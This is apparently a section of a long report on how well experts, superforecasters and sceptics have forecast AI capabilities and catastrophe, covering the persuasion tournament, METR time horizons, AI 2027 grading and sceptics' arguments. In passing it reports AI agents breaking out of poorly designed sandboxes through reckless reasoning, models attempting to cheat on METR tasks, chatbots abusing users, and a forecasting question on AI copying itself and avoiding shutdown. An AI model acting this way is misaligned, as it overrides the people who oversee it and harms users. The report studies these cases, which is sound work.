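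Outsiders can still learn from smaller disasters, near misses and the extinction of other species, because these leave records. The selection effect is also much weaker for a catastrophe as LEAP defines it, since most people could survive the death of a tenth of humanity and record it.

Before the first atomic test in 1945, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists had no base rate for this danger because no earlier explosion had been nearly as hot. Hans Bethe and others instead calculated how quickly the burning gas would lose energy, and found that it would cool too fast for the reaction to spread. Other physicists could check the calculation without trusting Bethe or counting how many people agreed with him. Nobody has a comparable calculation to show that superintelligence is safe or that it is deadly.

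## How forecasts about AI have turned out

The record of AI forecasts goes back to the 1950s. Most of them are about what AI would be able to do and when, so they test the capability claim far better than the claims about catastrophe and extinction.

### Early predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who co-wrote some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. All three predictions were far off, though few people knew more about AI than Simon and Minsky.

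In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software did become good at spotting abnormalities in scans, but hospitals still train and hire radiologists, who also perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was wrong about the timing. He has also erred in the other direction, since until 2023 he thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 years away.

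In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose date had not yet come, and experts' dates looked much like those of lay people. Armstrong and Sotala did not compare how accurate the experts and lay people were, but the similarity between their dates suggests that knowledge of AI had little influence on what they predicted.

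### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs LEAP, tested whether experts and superforecasters could change each other's minds about threats to humanity. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Together they answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and some about the year 2100.

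The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams, and in the last stage each team also read another team's arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the design rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

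Prizes for predicting extinction correctly would make little sense, because nobody could collect them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that most of the money instead rewarded participants for persuading others, for forecasting smaller events that might lead to a disaster, such as a limited nuclear exchange, and for guessing what other participants would forecast. The last method gives people a reason to think hard about a question that nobody can settle yet.

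A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, as it later did in LEAP, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the medians for all causes together, and Astral Codex Ten those for AI:

| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
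| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction through AI | 3% | 0.4% |

The gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest on AI and smallest on nuclear war. Four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants.

### Why the two sides did not converge

Two people who share their evidence and weigh it impartially should move closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely where no result would embarrass them. They point out that the people most convinced of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how much AI risk others would forecast.

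Participants offered more ordinary explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that the organisers spread the discussion over dozens of questions, though he would have preferred to focus on a few decisive ones. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. Another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one forecast and then waiting more than a week for a reply.

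The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup and 51% dropped out, compared with 9% and 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected that the experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world are the most open to unorthodox ideas. If so, the selection effect that raises risk estimates within the AI safety community also raised the experts' median here.

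The participants most and least concerned about AI differed in their estimates of extinction risk but gave similar answers on 45 shorter-term indicators. When the organisers later asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Most of the dispute was therefore about what very capable AI would do to people.

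### Scoring the tournament's short-term questions

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about language models' scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

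| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, these likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour. But a single surge in the abilities of language models explains all four, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone.

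The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, rather than because they knew more. They expected faster progress on climate technology too, but there both groups predicted too much and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

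Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting on their own subjects and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Yet the typical individual in either group did no better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule's good record is no guide to whether a disaster will happen, because the rule is right every year until one does.

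The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. The participants cannot all have made the same errors, because combining their forecasts would then not have helped. But the median was no more accurate than extending the trend.

### Mathematics came early and laundry came late

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016 about when AI will reach particular milestones. In 2016, the median respondent expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do so by about the end of 2022. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian students, around 2050. In 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best student had scored 90. But respondents also expected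 a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and none could.

The date researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, from 2060 to 2047. It is too early to score either forecast, because both dates are still in the future. But the revision shows that progress between 2022 and 2023 surprised the respondents, many of whom build AI systems themselves.

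LEAP's experts were surprised in the same direction. In August and September 2025, they forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carried a million-dollar prize. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. One expert cited a remark made that June by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. In November 2026, a proof that AI had helped to find appeared for one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

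LEAP's detailed criteria will determine whether this counts as a success. One panellist noted that AI's contribution had to be something people would probably not have produced without it. Others gave low probabilities for 2027 and 2030 partly because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. A quarter of the experts had given a probability of at least 50% by 2030, and a single surprise is weak evidence about a panel's calibration. This one is stronger evidence when combined with the olympiad result and the Putnam forecast, because all three came earlier than the typical expert thought likely.

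Other forecasters were no more certain. By November 2025, 230 people on the prediction site Metaculus had answered isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), putting the chance at 38%. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter, requiring AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. Its median forecast in mid-2026 was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered.

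### The length of tasks AI can do

The evaluation organisation METR measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it is likely to complete 80% of the time. When Wave 8 of the LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. That was only about 18 minutes short of the median expert's forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

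Insiders also underestimated AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated it at about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

It may be impossible to say exactly how wrong these forecasts were. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its original tasks include too few long ones. The estimates also depend on how cheating is scored. In June, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range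 of uncertainty from 13 hours to more than a year. A forecaster who had said 15 hours could be nearly right or too low by a factor of more than 18, depending on the scoring rule.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is also getting harder to measure. Progress is slower where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI in one exercise, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Forecasts based on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore give too early a date for AI that can replace a researcher.

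### Insiders who expected too much

Some recent forecasts by insiders predicted progress sooner than it came. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later the share was far lower worldwide, though he soon said that the forecast had come true inside Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. A two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness* (2026) judged three of the essay's main predictions on track, four undecided, and one, that open-source models would fade, clearly wrong.

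The most detailed forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher. In the scenario, AI automates programming early in 2027, takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario includes many checkable details, and the project graded those for 2025 itself. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

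The largest miss among the test scores was on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs. The scenario predicted that the best model would score 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The authors graded their own forecasts and disclosed the choices they made in doing so. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of first grouping them by subject, would have raised the result from about 65% to 75%. Progress on METR's time horizons was at 104% of the pace in the authors' forecasting model but only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error.

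If progress had stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence would have arrived by about mid-2029 instead of the end of 2027. The authors' expected dates had already moved later during 2025, then moved sharply earlier in November 2026, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

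Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that if METR is right, AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. They now think that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Within a year, the same people judged their scenario too fast and then too slow. They deserve credit for publishing both judgments, but an outsider should treat any single date from them as provisional.

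Outsiders also cannot check the evidence behind the latest change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

Other companies' data point to slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI for real research. Naam extrapolates from another index of AI ability and estimates that the 80% horizon on METR-style tasks is 26.7 hours in September 2026. On the companies' own work, the horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI (133 times shorter) and 9 minutes at Google (177 times shorter). Critics replied that Anthropic may be far ahead of both, and that some of the tasks in the companies'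 data may have been impossible.

The 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction, not a METR measurement. If it is roughly right, LEAP's experts greatly underestimated how well AI would do on the benchmark, while anyone who took the benchmark as a measure of everyday work expected far too much of AI there. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed in a similar way. Recent forecasters have tended to underestimate AI on well-defined problems, and insiders in particular have sometimes overestimated how soon it would do whole jobs.

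### Why the record says little about catastrophe

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have no comparable record, because the most important ones concern events that have not happened and dates that are still far away. To see whether accuracy over two or three years could help in judging forecasts of distant risks, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero. With so few questions, only some of them about AI, the institute could have missed a real connection. But at present, neither people who fear AI nor people who dismiss that fear can claim to forecast better.

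Being wrong about capabilities should still affect some estimates of risk. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction through AI at about 1% if AGI arrives by 2070, so a typical member of the group who doubted AGI in 2022 and now expects it by then should raise their estimate to about that figure. That is nearly three times their original estimate, but only a third of the experts' 3%. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most did not want to change their forecasts. But on Metaculus, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten. Both groups had seen the same progress, so they must have disagreed about what it meant for the danger.

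A few forecasts of small-scale misbehaviour can now be checked. *AI 2027* predicted that in 2025 no chatbot in public use would, without a user's encouragement, misbehave as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The forecasters list this as only a possible counterexample because users had prompted part of the behaviour. If it counts, the forecast was slightly too optimistic, even though the group is well known for its pessimism. One such case cannot show whether people who study misbehaving chatbots can predict what a superintelligence would do.

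Without feedback, forecasters also cannot learn which way of expressing very small probabilities works best for them. When the institute surveyed the public alongside the tournament, people who expressed the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. One of the institute's employees thought the wording probably affected the tournament's experts and superforecasters less, because they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. A commenter replied that this left open how much less, and nobody had tested the effect on either group. Even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction through AI.

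More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%. The answer will add to the record of forecasts about AI capabilities, but the extinction questions run to 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an existential catastrophe through AI by 2100 at 20% and the others at 0.12%, to search for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates.

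## Testing sceptical outsiders by the same standards

People who dismiss fears about AI have not yet shown that they forecast better than people who share them, so their doubts need the same scrutiny as the insiders' alarm. Like insiders, sceptics read one another, have products and reputations to protect, and make forecasts that turn out wrong.

### What the sceptics argue

The science writer Philip Ball (2026) is less interested in the insiders' probabilities than in why the news takes them so seriously. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that journalists assume the people who build a technology must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter reacted with shock but did not challenge him. Ball quotes the linguist Emily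 Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". If they are right, their complaint removes one reason for believing insiders, but it is not evidence that AI is safe.

*What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which describes people who fear AI and people who promote it as two sides of one coin. It says both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be powerful and autonomous. The book calls the evidence for the feared scenarios thin or "even nonexistent".

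The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the extinction claim but accepts much of the rest. He writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, but he does not expect them to try to take over any time soon. Even if they did try, he argues, they would still have to kill everyone, and he has never seen anyone in AI safety explain convincingly how they would do it. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt, but finds its account of the extinction weak. He adds that people who imagine a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work.

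*AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports Marcus's view that AI will cost lives and that companies cannot regulate themselves. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development but not the later statement about extinction, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023).

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told Fortune that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, combines two separate remarks. His "zero concerns" were about the summer's break-ins by AI agents. He said the agents did exactly what people had asked, and blamed sandboxes (isolated test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed". According to a Korean news story, 박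 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he argued in Seoul that AI improves gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear.

LeCun's explanation of the break-ins resembles that of the security specialists Hall interviewed, who saw mostly a security problem. In July Anthropic similarly described its own models' break-ins as failures of operations more than of alignment. By September it had changed its emphasis, saying that botched test set-ups had made the break-ins possible but that the models had gone ahead because of biased reasoning and recklessness. Both explanations can be true. A better sandbox would have stopped the break-ins, but it would not have made the models less reckless, and customers use AI agents outside sandboxes.

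LeCun has worked in AI for four decades and still builds it, so he is an insider. Jerry Kaplan, another veteran of the field, also thinks the pessimists are wrong (Lehmann 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). Distance from the field therefore doesn't fully explain scepticism. The sceptics also don't share one theory. Bender doubts that AI is becoming autonomous and powerful, Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, and LeCun is trying to build more capable machines himself.

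### Shared sources and distrust

Some sceptics draw on the same few people. The reading list by Bender and colleagues includes at least five items by or with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the institute where Hanna has worked. Ball relies on Bender for his point about expertise. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* (2026), the journalist Josh Marshall relies on Marcus for the claim that worried insiders know little about the fields from which they expect disaster to come. Marshall admits that he lacks Marcus's knowledge. But nobody has measured how strongly errors correlate among sceptics or among insiders.

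A small mistake shows how shared sources can spread errors. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, repeats another critic's report that Coxon worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, though she allows that it may have been a few months. Marcus thinks that false claims about Coxon's time there may have come from an inaccurate AI-written profile. The length of his employment has no bearing on extinction, but critics repeated a detail that suited them with little checking. A fellow sceptic did object, as one would hope in a group that corrects itself.

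LeCun calls Amodei "deluded" and effective altruism "super toxic", and says its followers in AI companies suffer from paranoia. The description of *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, refers to AI safety "grifters". As in an echo chamber, such descriptions give people a reason to ignore whatever a safety researcher reports, including test results. Some people who worry about AI risk discredit doubters in a similar way. Futrelle's title, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), likens doubters to people who reject established science. Among the sceptics, though, Marcus defended Coxon against attacks on his character, and Marshall warned fellow critics that dismissing every warning from the industry suits their existing assumptions too well.

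### Who becomes a sceptic, and what they stand to gain

Selection affects sceptics as well. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023, so the famous AI pioneers who remain sceptical are those whom that year's progress didn't persuade. In June 2023, LeCun called the threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*), and his view has hardly changed since. We can't tell from such steadiness alone whether it comes from good judgement or stubbornness.

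LeCun advises people not to listen to chief executives, because they have a vested interest in making their products seem powerful (Capacity, *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*, 2026). He also has an interest, because his company, AMI Labs, is developing world models for industry (Constantin, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, 2026). These systems are meant to predict what will happen in their surroundings, and they would attract more money if investors decided that language models were a dead end. Staff at Trail of Bits and HackerOne recommend the kind of security services their companies sell. Bender and colleagues put their own book first on their reading list, though royalties are a far smaller interest than a company.

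Jensen Huang has the largest financial interest, because his company Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use to train AI. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suspects the people who warn of it of hidden motives. A slowdown would reduce Nvidia's sales, so Huang would probably say this whether or not the danger was real, and his statement is almost no evidence about the danger. Taken literally, a probability of 0% also means that nothing could change his mind, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

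Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it, and he complains that well-qualified commentators on AI forget this. Price helped to found a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, so he isn't neutral either, but readers can accept his principle without trusting him. It means that a sceptic who wants others to ignore the risk has to show that it is extremely small, which is much harder than showing that insiders exaggerate it.

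### Sceptical forecasts that failed and that held

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early sceptic. In 1965 he argued that programs following explicit rules would not acquire common sense, and that researchers such as Herbert Simon would miss their bold timetables. He was right on both counts, but he was also scornful of chess programs and lost a game to one in 1967.

Recent sceptics have a similarly mixed record.

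- **Physical common sense.** In January 2022 LeCun said that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering that question correctly.
- **Accumulating errors.** In 2023 LeCun argued that language models were doomed because they write one word or part of a word at a time. If each step has an independent chance e of going irretrievably wrong, an answer of n steps stays right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 steps and about 0.005% for 10,000. In practice models can notice and correct their mistakes, and by May 2026 METR estimated that one could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time.
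- **The value of language models.** In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), Marcus said people should stop putting all their attention on large language models, which he did not think were the right solution. The advances since then came largely from these models. He also said that nobody would ever solve the problem of their toxic output, and Grok's "MechaHitler" episode in 2025 suggests that nobody had by then.
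- **Olympiad mathematics.** The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament, who were mostly sceptical of AI risk, expected AI to win an olympiad gold medal in 2035. The experts said 2030, and it happened in 2025.
- **AI smarter than anyone.** In 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it and would have won.
- **Self-driving cars.** On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars and other technologies, which he has graded every year since. His doubts held up much better than carmakers' promises of driverless cars by about 2020.

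Sceptics in these examples were least accurate when they said what a method could never do, and most accurate when they said a technology would take longer to arrive than its promoters claimed. The examples are a poor sample because they are well known, and none is about catastrophe. LeCun has since narrowed one of his claims, saying in Seoul that today's AI merely replays existing knowledge except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions matter because insiders who fear recursive self-improvement expect AI to speed up its own development largely through software.

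Some forecasts are too vague to score. In 2012 Marcus called deep learning "a better ladder" that would not necessarily reach the moon, meaning AGI, and no result short of AGI could prove him wrong. His 2024 bet with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage is much easier to judge. Marcus will pay $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage will pay $20,000 if it cannot. At those stakes Brundage would expect to lose money unless he put the chance of success above about 91% (10 in 11), so he needs far more confidence than Marcus to take the bet. *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Futurism and Angelo, 2026) reports that both Marcus and LeCun also reject forecasts that AI will soon destroy huge numbers of jobs, and the next few years should test that view.

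### Epistemic trespassing

When Marcus objects that insiders understand AI but not war, he is accusing them of what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls *epistemic trespassing*. In a 2019 paper with that title, Ballantyne defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. One of his examples is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then insisted that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, a claim that clinical trials did not support.

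Trespassing is hard to avoid on what Ballantyne calls *hybridised questions*, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Whether AI could cause human extinction is an extreme case, because answering it takes some knowledge of machine learning, computer security, biology, warfare, economics and politics, and no one is an expert in all of them. An AI engineer trespasses when forecasting how governments will respond to a crisis or whether anyone would survive a pandemic. Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong in this way, since he understood the software much better than the job.

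The sceptics also make claims outside their fields. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, not a military historian. LeCun is an authority on neural networks but not on network security or the mental health of Anthropic's staff. Bender's knowledge of language bears directly on whether a chatbot understands what it writes, but much less on whether a system that understands nothing could still disable a power grid.

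A trespasser may say that the other field has no relevant evidence, or that skill in one field carries over to another. Ballantyne thinks people who say this often know too little about the other field to tell, so they should usually be less confident. Someone who puts the risk at 95% would become less confident by lowering the estimate, but someone who puts it at 0% would have to raise it.

People who make claims outside their own field are sometimes right. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had measured unusual amounts of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in rock from the right period. Many palaeontologists resisted the idea, but geologists later identified a huge crater of the right age in Mexico. An AI researcher who worked with epidemiologists and military planners on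 how a catastrophe might unfold would likewise deserve more attention than one who guessed alone.

### How an outsider can qualify

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe another way to become competent. They distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the work of a field, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk about that work as its practitioners do. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with specialists, not from books alone. This expertise can be enough for someone to ask good questions and notice weak answers.

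Collins tested this on himself after decades of studying gravitational-wave physicists. He had never built a detector and could not do the mathematics. In an experiment reported in 2006, he and a physicist in the field both answered technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to tell from the answers which one was the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two picked Collins.

A similar test would help to sort critics of AI safety. If a sceptic can explain instrumental convergence so well that safety researchers mistake the explanation for a colleague's, the sceptic is not rejecting the argument out of ignorance. Many of the least worried respondents in Field's survey would fail, since they did not know the term. Insiders could also take the test by trying to pass as economists or security specialists. But outsiders who learn a field's language only from its members may pick up their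 assumptions along with their vocabulary.

### An attempt to change minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

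Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls. They also proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of the long-run risk. The project defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy.

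| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe through AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds people's cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
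| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups moved slightly closer, but much of the movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%).

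The most useful crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. This is partly mathematical, because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by their likelihood. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% therefore cannot see more than a 10% chance of it ever rising to 1%, since 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. The expected change is small even if a positive finding would greatly alarm that sceptic.

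### What the two groups disagreed about

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause. In a final survey, members of each group summarised the other's best arguments, mostly in terms the other group would have recognised. But the sceptics left out one argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own case was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Each group had treated a different outcome as the default and asked the other to prove the exception.

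The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, the comparison that makes AI look most dangerous. The groups agreed about how likely very capable AI was by 2100, but disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. One sceptic made a version of the bubble argument, complaining that the other team "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity".

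In comments on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, one reader wrote that an argument is probably weak if it fails to move careful, accurate forecasters after so many hours. Another replied that the organisers had chosen these forecasters for their scepticism, so their resistance was much weaker evidence than resistance from randomly chosen forecasters would have been. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to the concerned group, whose members the organisers chose because they were worried. With 11 people on each side, the result shows that informed disagreement can survive a long debate, but not which side is right.

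It is also difficult to know how much to expect people to change their beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run a study together and look at the result, but nobody can test claims about the year 2100 that way.

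The collaboration is evidence that neither side merely lacks information. If each side had simply never heard the other's case, the sceptics' 80 hours of exposure and the concerned group's 31 should have changed their views more. Both lacked evidence that did not yet exist, and they disagreed about how much weight to give the existing evidence. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on interviews about AI, sorts such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. New facts can settle a factual premise, but not what counts as a catastrophe or how far to trust a long theoretical argument.

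New evidence could still matter a great deal to both groups. The sceptics said that demonstrations of AI seeking power or of new lethal technologies would move them most, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people infer that a trusted colleague who changes position has seen something important, but they could not rule out conformity. Either way, sceptics, like insiders, rely partly on the judgement of people who already agree with them.

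## How an outsider should adjust a probability

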